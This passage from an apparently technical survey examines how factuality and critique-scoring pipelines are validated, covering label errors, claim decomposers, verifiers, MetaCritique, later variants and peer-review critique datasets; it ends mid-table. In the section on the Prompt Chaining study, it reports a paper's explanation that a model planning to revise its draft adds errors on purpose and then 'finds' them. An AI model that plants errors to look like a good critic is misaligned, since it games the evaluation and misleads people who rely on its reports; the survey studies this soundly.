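### Telling model errors from label errors

When a model disagrees with a human label, either could be wrong, so somebody has to judge the claim again without knowing which verdict came from which source. Nahum and colleagues did this for four datasets on factual consistency. Two experts, both co-authors, rejudged the items where a group of models disagreed with the original label. They saw neither label, and the items came in random order. The experts agreed with the models in about 46% of cases, and in more than two-thirds when the models were over 95% confident. Depending on the dataset, between 6% and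 21% of the sampled labels turned out to be wrong.

Correcting errors in the human labels moved GPT-4 from third place to first among nine models. A DeBERTa model fell from second to eighth, perhaps because it had trained on labels from the same datasets and learned their errors.

Blind rejudging is better than the method in *Verifying the Verifiers*, where the readers saw the model's argument. But both projects reviewed only the claims where the model and the labels disagreed, and such a review can raise the model's score but never lower it. Suppose a verifier matches 80 of 100 labels, and experts side with it on 10 of the other 20. Its measured accuracy rises to 90%. If the verifier and the annotators were both wrong on 5 of the 80 matches, its real accuracy is 85%, but those 5 errors go unnoticed because no one reviews the matches. Huang and colleagues reported an increase of this kind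 for their own verifier, from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

The share of wrong labels among reviewed disagreements also isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, makes this distinction. A model with web search judged 23.8% of 998 suspicious answers to be mislabelled, but those questions were selected because other models had disagreed with the official answer.

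Hidden claims with known answers can expose shared errors, as they did in *DeepFact*, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Checking a random sample of the agreements is more direct. Seo and colleagues left 1,405 items unread because early tests suggested that few had problems. At their pace of about four minutes per item, two people could each read the same 100 of these items in about 13 hours between them. If they found no wrong labels, then probably fewer than 3% of the 1,405 labels, or about 42, would be wrong.

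## Experiments that change one component at a time

Even with good human labels, a wrong final score doesn't show which part of the pipeline caused it. To find the cause, researchers can keep the texts fixed, replace one component (the decomposer, the verifier or the evidence), and score again. Because the texts are the same, any change in the score comes from how they were scored.

Swapping one component measures how sensitive the score is to that component, but it doesn't show which setting is right. If a critique scores 0.70 with one decomposer and 0.60 with another, its true precision could be either number or neither, and finding out requires human labels.

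### Swapping the decomposer

Wanner and colleagues used the original FActScore data, which has biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models. They split each biography into claims using seven methods and checked the claims with the LLaMA verifier. Results for six of the methods are below, averaged over the 12 models. The seventh, FActScore's prompt with fewer worked examples, scored the same as the full prompt.

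| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Share the source sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Prompt from Chen and others (2023) | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse added | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt, a rule-based parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

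PredPatt scores low because it extracts phrases from a grammatical parse and has a language model rewrite them as sentences, with results such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The five prompted decomposers differ by only 2.3 points on average, but the differences for individual models are larger. GPT-4's biographies scored from 51.1% to 56.1%, depending on the decomposer. Alpaca 65B beat InstructGPT by 3.3 points with FActScore's prompt but lost by 0.4 points with WiCE's.

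The finest and the coarsest of the prompted decomposers both scored 33.0%, so finer splitting didn't steadily raise precision, although the algebra suggests it often should. The finest decomposer may have repeated fewer true facts, or the verifier may have wrongly rejected more of that decomposer's very short claims. Human labels on both sets of claims would distinguish these explanations, but the study has none.

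The worked examples in the prompt mattered more than the instructions. Chen's prompt and FActScore's share examples but give different instructions, and their results are almost identical. Wanner and colleagues' prompt uses new examples, which break sentences into single properties and relations in the style of Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, and it produced about 11 more claims per biography.

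Wanner and colleagues proposed DecompScore to decide which decomposer was best. The verifier checks each extracted claim against the original sentence instead of Wikipedia, and DecompScore is the average number of supported claims per text. Invented subclaims don't count, and dropping content lowers the total, so a higher score should mean a better decomposition. Their own prompt scored highest at 42.3, compared with 31.7 for FActScore's prompt and 20.0 for WiCE's.

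DecompScore also rises when a decomposer over-splits. From "Florey and Chain turned penicillin into a usable drug", a decomposer could extract one claim about Florey, one about Chain, and a third that penicillin is a drug. The sentence supports all three, so the score triples. Repeating a claim raises the score just as much. PredPatt scored 29.2, well above WiCE's prompt, even though the source sentence did not support one in seven of PredPatt's claims. A decomposer could also skip the hardest sentence in every critique and make up the loss by splitting the others more finely.

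Wanner and colleagues report that a separate entailment model gives nearly the same counts (a correlation of 0.998). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models accept most claims, so their counts would correlate strongly even if they disagreed about which claims to reject.

Their most practical suggestion is to delete any claim that the source sentence doesn't support before checking the rest. This removes invented subclaims but can't restore dropped content, and it can change which texts are included in the average. With FActScore's prompt, filtering removed under 2% of the claims from ChatGPT's biographies but raised their score from 52.2% to 59.9%. Removing so few claims could raise a score pooled across all claims by only about one point, so some whole texts, probably refusals to answer, must have dropped out of the average.

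### Easier claims against added noise

Hu and colleagues had human verdicts to compare with, though on whole texts rather than single claims. Their pipeline splits a text, searches for evidence on each subclaim, combines the verifier's scores with a harmonic mean, and accepts the text if the result is above 0.5. The baseline checks the text without splitting it. Balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance, went up in some cases and down in others:

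| Texts | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore's decomposer | WiCE's | FActScore's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 382 Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| 382 Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| 184 ChatGPT answers (FELM) | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| 184 ChatGPT answers (FELM) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

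Small differences on FELM mean little, since a two-point difference is only about four answers. The losses with FActScore's decomposer are more convincing, at nine points with MiniCheck on WiCE and seven with GPT-4o-mini on FELM.

F1 makes splitting look much better than it is. MiniCheck's F1 on FELM rose from 0.48 to 0.68 with WiCE's decomposer, but splitting mostly made MiniCheck more lenient. A verifier that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 0.70, since the published percentages imply that 99 of the 184 answers are supported.

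Hu and colleagues read cases where the baseline gave the right verdict but splitting led to a wrong one. They sorted the errors into omission, ambiguity, over-decomposition and alteration of meaning, which roughly match the dropped content, lost context, over-splitting and changed meaning described earlier. One omission reduced a claim about what other countries had proved to "Other countries have proved something." In one alteration, a text credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and the decomposer wrote four claims stating that they had not. All four claims are true, so a verifier could accept the false text.

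GPT-4o then labelled errors in a larger set of decompositions, and people agreed with its labels on 83% of a sample of 100. The paper plots the error frequencies without listing exact figures, but they support the earlier contrast between FActScore's decomposer, which over-splits, and VeriScore's, which omits information. FActScore's decomposer also produced more ambiguity on single claims than on long answers, because a short claim has little left to split. The frequencies don't show how much harm each error causes. The categories also come only from cases where splitting hurt, so they give no information about errors that left the verdict right.

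Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let A be the verifier's accuracy on text of a given complexity, e the chance that one search returns misleading evidence, and E_d and E_r the total errors from splitting and from all the searches:

accuracy without splitting = A(whole text) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(subclaims) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r)

Suppose splitting raises a weak verifier's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and a strong one's from 0.85 to 0.90, with e = 0.03, E_d = 0.05 and E_r = 0.10. Overall accuracy then rises from 0.58 to 0.64 for the weak verifier and falls from 0.82 to 0.77 for the strong one. The study did not measure the error terms, so the formula is an untested explanation that fits the results. It also assumes that every error makes the verdict wrong, although errors can cancel.

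The researchers tested whether complexity matters by changing the length of the input. When they added the preceding sentences to each WiCE claim, splitting helped slightly instead of hurting, with MiniCheck scoring 55.5% without splitting and 55.6% to 56.5% with it. This is weak support, since all these scores are close to chance. The researchers also kept each claim's original label, even though nobody had checked the added sentences. Cutting the FELM answers into short claims had the opposite effect, making all three decomposers do slightly worse than no splitting.

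A third, more informative test used 3,000 combinations of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers, and GPT-4o had to split each into an exact number of subclaims. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine subclaims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 unsplit to 0.73 with six subclaims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. For this kind of pipeline, it seems reasonable to split a text into no more subclaims than it has sentences.

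The rule that splitting helps weak verifiers and hurts strong ones is less dependable. When Llama 3.1 8B split a set of political claims, GPT-4o-mini, the strongest verifier in the study, did better with all three decomposition prompts than without splitting. Changing the decomposer in this design also changes the search queries, and therefore the evidence, so the experiment can't separate the effects of bad splitting from those of bad retrieval.

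### Fitting claim size to the verifier

If verifiers differ in how large a claim they can handle, the decomposer could adjust the size of its claims to suit the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) measured a claim's size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so that one fact has size 0, two have size 1 and four have size 2. The study merged the human-written facts in the FActScore data in pairs to make larger claims, and recorded each verifier's confidence, defined as the gap between its probabilities for "true" and "false".

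With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident on claims containing a single fact, while a fine-tuned T5 model was most confident on claims containing four. T5's peak is hardly worth acting on, though, because its confidence stayed between about 0.535 and 0.538 regardless of the number of facts.

Lu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small network that decides whether to split each claim again. Its reward was the change in the verifier's confidence, because the new subclaims had no human labels. A text counted as true only if all its subclaims passed. On claims with two or four facts, confidence was on average 0.07 higher than with four fixed prompts.

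Averaged over these claims and three ways of prompting the verifier, accuracy rose from about 0.38 to 0.51 on PerplexityAI's biographies but fell from about 0.74 to 0.63 on ChatGPT's. Lu and colleagues describe the ChatGPT result as a large gain in confidence with a negligible gain in accuracy, but their published figures show a drop in accuracy on average.

The difference probably arises because most of PerplexityAI's claims are true, while most of ChatGPT's contain an error. When the verifier's prompt included examples, all four fixed decomposers had an accuracy of exactly 0.835 on ChatGPT's four-fact claims, and three of the four had 0.392 on PerplexityAI's. Identical scores like these suggest that the pipeline was rejecting every claim, which can easily happen when one failed subclaim is enough to reject the whole claim. The trained network seems to have made the pipeline accept more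 claims, which raised accuracy on PerplexityAI's and lowered it on ChatGPT's. Without the human labels, the rise in confidence would have looked like an improvement on both sets.

### Matching the evidence to each subclaim

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the components in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, because they had human labels on the subclaims as well as on the whole claims. They took 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking-news events and linked each to news articles published within two days of the event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 subclaims using FActScore's method, and people checked the results.

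Three doctoral students labelled each subclaim true, false or unverified, and highlighted the fewest sentences needed to justify the label. On 300 subclaims that all three labelled, their agreement was 0.81 on Bennett's S, which assumes that raters who guess choose each label equally often. With three labels, this means they agreed about 87% of the time.

The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false, except for rumours that people had marked unverified. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.564 when given the unsplit rumour and all its articles. The researchers then added the subclaims and varied both the source of the subclaim labels and the evidence provided, which was either the full set of articles repeated after every subclaim or only the highlighted sentences for that subclaim.

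| Subclaim labels | Full evidence repeated | Matched evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Human | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Predicted by Qwen | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| Predicted by a graph neural network | 0.442 | 0.584 |

Splitting clearly helped only with both human labels and matched evidence, a statistically significant gain of 0.063. With human labels but repeated evidence, the gain of 0.023 was not significant (p = 0.12). With matched evidence but no human labels, splitting did slightly worse than not splitting, perhaps because a few isolated sentences give the model too little context.

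Macro-F1 was lowest, at about 0.43 or 0.44, in the most realistic condition, which used predicted labels and one set of evidence for the whole text, as a working system usually does. When every subclaim comes with the same long articles, the judge apparently has trouble matching passages to subclaims, which makes wrong labels harder to detect. Evidence matched to each subclaim makes these mistakes easier to detect. In one example, 148 people were on board the Germanwings plane that crashed in 2015, according to a rumour, but the sentence highlighted for that subclaim listed 144 passengers and six crew.

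The results with predicted labels seem to come from a smaller test set, with only about 55 rumours labelled true or false, so they aren't strictly comparable with the other rows. The matched evidence is also better than any search engine could supply, because the annotators chose those sentences to justify their own verdicts. Even the rows with predicted labels benefit from that human work, so 0.596 and 0.584 probably overestimate how well an automatic system would do.

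Akhter and colleagues ran a simpler comparison on two other datasets, which had no human subclaim labels or matched evidence. Adding subclaims and repeating the evidence made no significant difference on 163 claims about COVID-19 (0.737 unsplit, 0.725 split). On 1,181 claims from the fact-checking dataset MMM-Fact, the same change lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

They also conclude that a subclaim verifier should label a subclaim "unverified" rather than guess. The graph network gave that label to 35% of subclaims, against 16% for Qwen. It was much worse at labelling subclaims (a macro-F1 of 0.46 against 0.57) but nearly as useful for judging whole rumours with matched evidence. The advice is sensible, but this is weak evidence for it. The graph network's result varied by 0.12 between runs, and it recognised only 4% of the false subclaims, so it would be a poor choice for finding a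 critic's mistakes.

The Germanwings rumour also shows why good subclaim labels don't guarantee a good overall verdict. Three of its four subclaims are true and the fourth gives the wrong number of people, so its precision is 0.75. A rule that requires every subclaim to pass would reject the rumour, but its human label is "true" because the crash mattered more than the exact count.

### Changing the run, the evidence and the recall target

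In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the scoring choices mattered more than the training methods under study. Llama 3.1 8B and five versions of it trained to be more accurate answered the same prompts, and VeriScore scored their long answers. Two scoring runs with no deliberate changes between them extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. Different lists can still give similar scores, but extracting claims only once hides this source of noise.

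Three deliberate changes had large effects on the untrained model's biographies:

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision | 0.351 | 0.140 |
| Irrelevant claims no longer count as correct | Precision | 0.351 | 0.283 |
| Recall target raised from 5 claims to 29 | F1 | 0.442 | 0.331 |

Four of the five trained models had precision within 0.07 of the untrained model's. The fifth, which had learned to answer in a word or two, differed by more.

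Replacing web search with Wikipedia as the evidence, while keeping the same claims and verifier, lowered precision by about 20 points for every model that wrote full answers. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, but web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. Many true details about a person's life are not in their Wikipedia article. The swap also moved two trained models, FLAME and FactGRPO, from below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

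Web search finds more support for claims than Wikipedia does, but some of that support may be mistaken, because a wider search can also turn up pages about someone else with the same name or pages that repeat an error. In the paper's human audit, people confirmed more of the acceptances based on web search but more of the rejections based on Wikipedia, which suggests that neither source is better in every respect.

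The third change concerns recall. These answers have no reference text, so VeriScore divides the number of supported claims by a target, K, and caps the result at 1:

recall = min(1, supported claims / K)

K is usually the median number of claims in the answers being compared, so it depends on which models are in the comparison. It was as low as 5 when the comparison included several models that gave very short answers, and 29 when one model was scored alone. An answer with 28 claims, 12 of them supported, has a precision of 0.43. Its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.60 if K is 5, but its recall drops to 0.41 and its F1 to 0.42 if K is 29.

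The order of the models on biographies was the same at every K, so the choice of K mostly makes scores from different papers incomparable. But it can also change a conclusion, as when adding one more training run to the comparison raised K from 20 to 23 and FactGRPO's small gain over the untrained model stopped being significant. Critiques have a similar problem when the reference critique combines points from several critics, because adding another critic to the reference can change the recall of every critic being scored.

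Another easily overlooked choice is how to score an answer with no claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives such answers a precision of zero. Leaving them out instead raised the precision of the model with one-word answers from 0.101 to 0.781 on general questions.

### Adding human labels to a swap

Having people judge the outputs of each setting is the simplest way to make a swap more informative. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* did this for four decomposers in a blinded audit. The audit shows which decomposer made better claims, but not how much of the error in the final score came from splitting.

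To measure that, people can do the splitting, the labelling, or both, on the same texts. In the earlier example of a critique with 100 claims, 70 of them correct, the four combinations give these precisions:

| | People label the claims | Verifier labels the claims |
|---|---|---|
| People split the text | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Decomposer splits the text | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Replacing only the verifier with people moves the score from 0.64 to 0.63, further from the correct 0.70. Someone who tried only that swap might conclude that the verifier was fine and the human labels were wrong. Replacing only the decomposer moves the score to 0.69, so most of the error comes from the decomposer. The top row is slow to produce because people have to split whole texts by hand, but a few dozen critiques would be enough to reveal an error of this size if it recurred in most of them.

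## MetaCritique: the first claim-level validation on critiques

Sun and colleagues published the first validation on critiques in January 2024 to test MetaCritique, their method for scoring critiques claim by claim. GPT-4 extracted all the claims and people labelled them, so the study covered only half of the two-by-two comparison. It provides good evidence about the verifier and much weaker evidence about the decomposer.

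### How GPT-4 produces the score

MetaCritique starts from a question, a model's answer and a critique of that answer. GPT-4 does the rest:

1. It writes its own answer to the question (the reference answer) and its own critique of the model's answer (the reference critique).
2. It splits both critiques into claims.
3. For precision, it labels each claim in the tested critique true or false, using the question, the model's answer and the reference answer. The prompt tells it to trust the question completely, the reference answer less, and the model's answer least.
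4. For recall, it decides whether the tested critique states or implies each claim in the reference critique.

GPT-4 writes out its reasoning before each label, so a person can check it.

In one example, a fill-in-the-blank question asks who the injured athlete in bed is, given that Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick. The model wrongly chose Kevin, although it explained that Nick was the one in bed. The critic model, Vicuna 33B, called the answer correct and asked for a clearer justification. GPT-4 extracted seven claims from this critique and labelled five of them true, including the advice to be clearer and more concise. It also judged that the critique covered two of the reference critique's five claims, but the critic never mentioned one of those two, that the model should interpret the question correctly.

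F1 = 2 × (5/7) × (2/5) / (5/7 + 2/5) = 20/39 = 0.51

(The paper prints 10/39, apparently because it left out the factor of 2.) The critic got the main point wrong, but its precision is still 0.71 because the verdict on the answer is only one of its seven claims.

### The data

The 100 questions and model answers come from Shepherd, a collection of critiques. They cover question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (whether one statement follows from another). Each answer had one human-written critique, and Sun and colleagues added two written by randomly chosen models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The human critiques averaged 3.31 claims, the model critiques 8.10, and GPT-4's reference critiques 7.02.

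Two postgraduate students then did the labelling in steps 3 and 4, and a third reviewed their work and settled disagreements. By these gold labels, 88% of the claims in human critiques were true, compared with 72% in model critiques. The human critiques covered slightly less of the reference (49% against 53%), and the average F1 per critique was 0.58 for both groups.

The human critiques had surprisingly high recall for their length. With 3.3 claims each, they covered 3.4 reference claims on average, while the model critiques covered 3.7 with 8.1 claims. A critique can cover more reference claims than it contains because one broad statement can imply several of them, and MetaCritique counts them all.

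### How accurate the labels were

Sun and colleagues asked another postgraduate to label samples of 100 claims as a human benchmark. The table also shows how a verifier that always answered "yes" would have scored, based on the gold labels.

| Question for the verifier | Labels | Always "yes" | GPT-4 | Further human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this claim in a human critique true? | 331 | 87.6% | 89.1% | 90% |
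| Is this claim in a model critique true? | 1,620 | 71.9% | 88.0% | 86% |
| Does the human critique cover this reference claim? | 702 | 48.7% | 85.5% | 86% |
| Does the model critique cover this reference claim? | 1,404 | 53.3% | 86.8% | 85% |

GPT-4 was about as accurate as the additional human on all four. The comparison is rough because 86 correct labels out of 100 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 78% to 91%.

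GPT-4's highest accuracy, on human critiques, is its least informative result. It labelled 295 of the 331 claims correctly, but accepting every claim would have got 290 right (87.6%). GPT-3.5 scored 81.9% on these claims, which is worse than accepting them all. GPT-4's results on model critiques and on coverage are much stronger evidence, because it beat accepting every claim by 16 to 37 points.

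Writing the reference answer first also helped. When GPT-4 had to work out the right answer and check the claim in one step, its accuracy on model critiques fell from 88.0% to 81.5%.

### Correlation with the gold scores

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the automatic scores for whole critiques correlated with the gold F1. Their baseline was a single GPT-4 rating of each critique on a scale from 1 to 7.

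| Automatic score | Correlation, human critiques | Correlation, model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCritique F1 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| MetaCritique recall alone | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| MetaCritique precision alone | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| MetaCritique F1, open models as verifiers | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Single GPT-4 rating | 0.51 | 0.39 |

MetaCritique's F1 also agreed with the gold F1 on which critique was better in 77% of pairs, while the single rating agreed in only 33%. The 33% is below the 50% expected from a coin toss, probably because whole-number ratings often tie.

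This comparison favours MetaCritique, though, because the gold F1 uses the same claims, references and formula as the automatic F1, and only the labels differ. The single rating follows a different standard, under which a critique that calls a wrong answer correct can get at most 3 out of 7. The critique of the Kevin answer would therefore get a very low rating, but its F1 of 0.51 is not far below average. Many readers would agree with the rating. Showing that MetaCritique is closer to human opinion in general would require people to judge whole critiques without using its claims.

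The open-model result also suggests how much the shared claims and formula contribute to the agreement with the gold F1. WizardLM 70B, which labelled precision, was right on 72.3% of the claims in model critiques, barely more than the 71.9% it would have scored by accepting every claim. The resulting F1 still correlated at 0.71 with the gold F1. Most of that agreement must come from recall, which another WizardLM model labelled more accurately.

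### What people did not check claim by claim

People judged how well GPT-4 split critiques into claims only by rating each list of claims from 1 to 7. The averages were high, at 6.72 for human critiques, 6.57 for model critiques and 6.79 for the reference critiques. But the scale combines dropped content, additions and redundancy in one number, so it doesn't show how often each occurred. A list that includes only some of the important claims should get 4 or less, and even a 7 requires only the "salient" claims. With an average of 6.57, anywhere from none to 14% of the ratings for model critiques could be 4 or less.

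One of the worked examples in the splitting prompt leaves out part of the critique. The critique objects to one detail, calls the answer otherwise adequate, and asks for one addition, but the example's list of claims includes only the objection and the request. This may have led GPT-4 to omit overall verdicts, which are often what a reader most wants from a critique.

The references were checked in the same way, with GPT-4's reference answers averaging 6.51 and its reference critiques 6.56. Since incorrect reference answers should get 3 or less, at most about 12% of the answer ratings can have been for incorrect answers. But a reference critique can get a 7 for pointing out the most important errors and making useful suggestions, while recall is computed as if the critique were complete, a stricter requirement that nobody tested.

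The gold scores have both problems too, because the annotators labelled GPT-4's claims and used GPT-4's references. If GPT-4 dropped a false claim from a critique, the gold and automatic precision scores are too high by the same amount. If the reference critique missed a real fault, a critic who found it gets no credit in either recall score. A correlation of 0.89 can't reveal these errors, since they affect the gold and automatic scores equally.

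### What the labelling errors do to the scores

The straight-line formula for an imperfect verifier shows how far GPT-4's labels might shift the scores for model critiques. If it makes mistakes equally often on true and false claims, its sensitivity and specificity both equal its accuracy, 0.88 for precision and 0.87 for recall:

measured precision = 0.12 + 0.72 × 0.76 = 0.67

measured recall = 0.13 + 0.53 × 0.74 = 0.52

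GPT-4's estimate of precision is five points too low and its estimate of recall only one point too low, although it is slightly less accurate on the recall task. This is because symmetric errors cancel when half the claims are true, and the gold recall of 0.53 happens to be close to half. For a critic who covered 90% of the reference, measured recall would be about 0.80.

If all the errors were in one direction instead, measured precision could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.84, and measured recall from 0.40 to 0.66.

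GPT-4's recall errors may be mostly false acceptances. Sun and colleagues also used the automatic method to rank several critics, including Shepherd's human writers. It gave the humans an average precision of 0.83, close to the gold average of 0.85, but an average recall of 0.61, compared with a gold average of 0.51. If these were the same 100 critiques, GPT-4 overestimated coverage, with roughly five false acceptances for every false rejection. The questionable match in the Kevin example is a false acceptance.

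A ten-point error in recall matters if its size varies between critics. PyPI's *Evaluate the Quality of Critique*, the page for the released software, ranks the model AUTO-J above GPT-3.5 by only 2.4 points of F1 (71.1 against 68.7). GPT-3.5 had the higher precision, so AUTO-J's lead comes entirely from recall.

### Do better-scoring critiques lead to better answers?

The refinement experiment tests the scores against people's preferences between revised answers, rather than against claim labels. For each question, GPT-4 revised the original answer twice, once with each model critique, and people chose the better revision. The revision based on the critique with the higher MetaCritique F1 won 51% of the time, lost 27% and tied 22%. Excluding ties, it won 65% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 75% if people judged all 100 pairs. Choosing critiques by precision alone (49% wins,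 29% losses) or recall alone (47% wins, 29% losses) worked nearly as well.

People judged the revised answers directly, so errors in splitting or in the references couldn't affect their verdicts, though they did affect the gold scores. But the check is only partly independent, because GPT-4 also revised the answers. A critique that matches GPT-4's own assessment of the answer would score well on recall and might also be easier for GPT-4 to use.

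*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gives some indirect support. It used MetaCritique to score the models that wrote critiques for training reward models, which predict the answers people prefer. Larger models' critiques tended to score higher and to be more useful for training.

A study with the same lead author found the opposite pattern. In *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 draft, criticize and revise news summaries, using either three separate prompts or a single prompt. The single-prompt critiques had more than twice the MetaCritique F1 (0.52 against 0.25), but GPT-4 rated the final summaries from the separate prompts higher. Two postgraduates also preferred them, by 16 to 9 with 5 ties, although a gap that small could easily be chance.

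The paper's explanation is that a model that knows it will revise its draft adds errors on purpose and then "finds" them. If so, the critiques may deserve their high scores and still be of little use. MetaCritique's F1 is therefore safer for comparing critiques of the same answer, as in the original experiment, than for comparing critiques of different answers. The paper also does not score GPT-4's critiques, because GPT-4 writes the references.

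### Later versions of the method

*SAFETY-J* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) made the most direct improvement by replacing GPT-4's references with human ones. Experts wrote the reference critiques for a model that judges whether chatbot answers are safe. An open model, Qwen-72B-Chat, split these critiques into 5,949 claims, which other experts reviewed. This removes two of the weaknesses in MetaCritique's recall. However, the same Qwen model still split the tested critiques and did the checking, and its scores determined which version's critiques the next version learned to prefer. A consistent bias in Qwen's labels would therefore carry over into training.

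Labels other than true and false can also suit critiques better. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) has separate categories for criticizing something that isn't a flaw, misjudging a flaw's severity, describing a flaw wrongly and making a bad suggestion. Under this scheme, annotators would not have to call advice such as "be more concise" true or false.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed how claims are matched. GPT-5 split people's written reasons for preferring one answer over another into a list, and a second model compared that list with the reasons other models gave. Each model reason could match only one human reason, so a single broad statement couldn't cover several points, whereas in MetaCritique it can.

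The best of 19 recent models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. This doesn't mean they are worse critics than the 2023 models that covered 53% of GPT-4's reference claims, because the references and the matching both differ. The evaluation also limited models to a short list of reasons. With a limit of five, the paper's example, recall on a case with seven human reasons can't exceed 5/7, or 0.71.

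They checked the splitting less closely than a claim-by-claim audit would. They read 93 of GPT-5's lists and found them faithful to the originals. If all 93 were fine, fewer than 4% of lists are probably unfaithful, but checking faithfulness mainly catches invented claims rather than omitted ones. The prompt told GPT-5 to remove generic subjective statements, so some omissions were intended. To test the matching, they swapped the model that did it, and the scores hardly changed (an R² of 0.98). This shows that the two models agree with each other but doesn't test whether they agree with people.

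Creative tasks remain a problem for recall. Sun and colleagues warn that when many good answers exist, useful suggestions vary so much that no reference critique can include them all. Wang and colleagues built a creative-writing test in which people wrote their reasons as separate points, so no model had to split them. But they removed the cases where the three annotators disagreed, reducing 350 samples to 207. Those are probably the cases where reasonable critics differ most, so the test doesn't resolve this problem.

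Some newer versions also define precision differently. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model reads both critiques and calculates precision as the share of the tested critique's arguments that match a human argument, so a true criticism that the human didn't make counts as an error. The F1 in *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also penalizes such criticisms, which helps explain why the paper's trained version of Gemma 3 12B scores only 0.19.

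*EnGRICH* has a more careful splitting prompt than MetaCritique. Its prompt requires GPT-5.5 to keep vague praise and unsupported assertions, and to quote the words that each claim comes from. A program could check those quotations, which would make invented claims easier to catch, but a person would still have to look for dropped content.

Li and colleagues accept that scores based on a reference don't fully capture whether a critique is useful, so they also measure how much critiques improve answers. On mathematics and programming questions, software checks the final answers, so no model or person has to judge them. Their critiques improved answers more than critiques from three other training methods did. But the gains depend on both the critiques and the choice of drafts, because the model being tested also chose which two of eight draft answers the editor would see.

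## Expert-labelled criticisms of scientific papers

Postgraduates produced the gold labels for MetaCritique by judging critiques of chatbot answers. Peer review is a harder test because it criticises a whole research paper, and often only specialists can tell whether a criticism is right. Specialists have now judged thousands of these criticisms one at a time.

Two datasets are useful here mainly for their labels. For ReviewCritique (2024), 40 researchers in natural language processing marked every sentence of a set of reviews as reliable or deficient. According to *PremiseCheck*, two of them independently labelled the reviews of each paper after reading the paper, all the reviews and the authors' reply, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements. CLAIMCHECK (2025) labels whether a criticism is grounded in the paper but not whether it is true, so it can't test a verifier's verdicts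 on truth.

### Rebuilding arguments with a logic solver

Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, wanted to detect "misinformed" review points. A question is misinformed if the paper already answers it, and a criticism is misinformed if it is false or rests on a false premise. Many criticisms leave some premises unstated, so a model rebuilds each argument in three steps:

1. It picks out the conclusion and the stated reasons, then writes a full list of premises, including unstated ones, and translates everything into formal logic.
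2. A logic solver checks whether the premises entail the conclusion. If they don't, or if the argument is circular, the model tries again.
3. The model translates the formal version back into English and judges whether it is faithful to the reviewer. If not, its objections go back to the first step.

The loop runs up to ten times, and three rounds were enough on average. It raised the share of logically valid reconstructions from 90% to 100%, and the average faithfulness rating people gave them from 2.9 to 4.5 out of 5. In one case, a reviewer said that a cheaper variant of a method would be interesting to see. The model kept this mild wording when it used the loop, but without it, the model turned the comment into a claim that the authors should have tried the variant.

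The solver can also cause errors. To make an argument valid, the model adds linking premises that nobody could dispute, such as one stating that a paper without insights on key questions lacks insights. These would inflate an average over premises, so Ryu and colleagues give trivial premises no weight. The solver can also lead the model to drop content. One reviewer asked whether a model could break up unfamiliar questions, and what made it combine the partial answers correctly. Either gap is enough to prove that the reviewed paper lacks insights, and the final premises assert only the first. Ryu and colleagues present this reconstruction as faithful, but it omits the second complaint, so no verifier will check it.

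Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours labelling 657 review points from a machine-learning conference. These were 143 questions, 92 bare assertions and 422 arguments, which contained 1,748 premises. Three people scored each item from 1 to 5, and the final label was usually the median. They scored an argument's premises only if the decomposer's reconstruction of it scored at least 4 for faithfulness, so the premise labels cover only arguments that the decomposer handled well. By these labels, 26.4% of questions and 15.2% of criticisms were misinformed.

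Agreement between annotators was moderate, even though they had a chance to correct clear mistakes. The paper measures it with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can handle ordered scores from several people. The median across five groups of annotators was 0.489, and individual groups ranged from 0.25 to 0.66. Eight models then scored the same review points:

| Type of review point | Agreement between people (median alpha) | Models' F1 | Models' kappa |
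|---|---|---|---|
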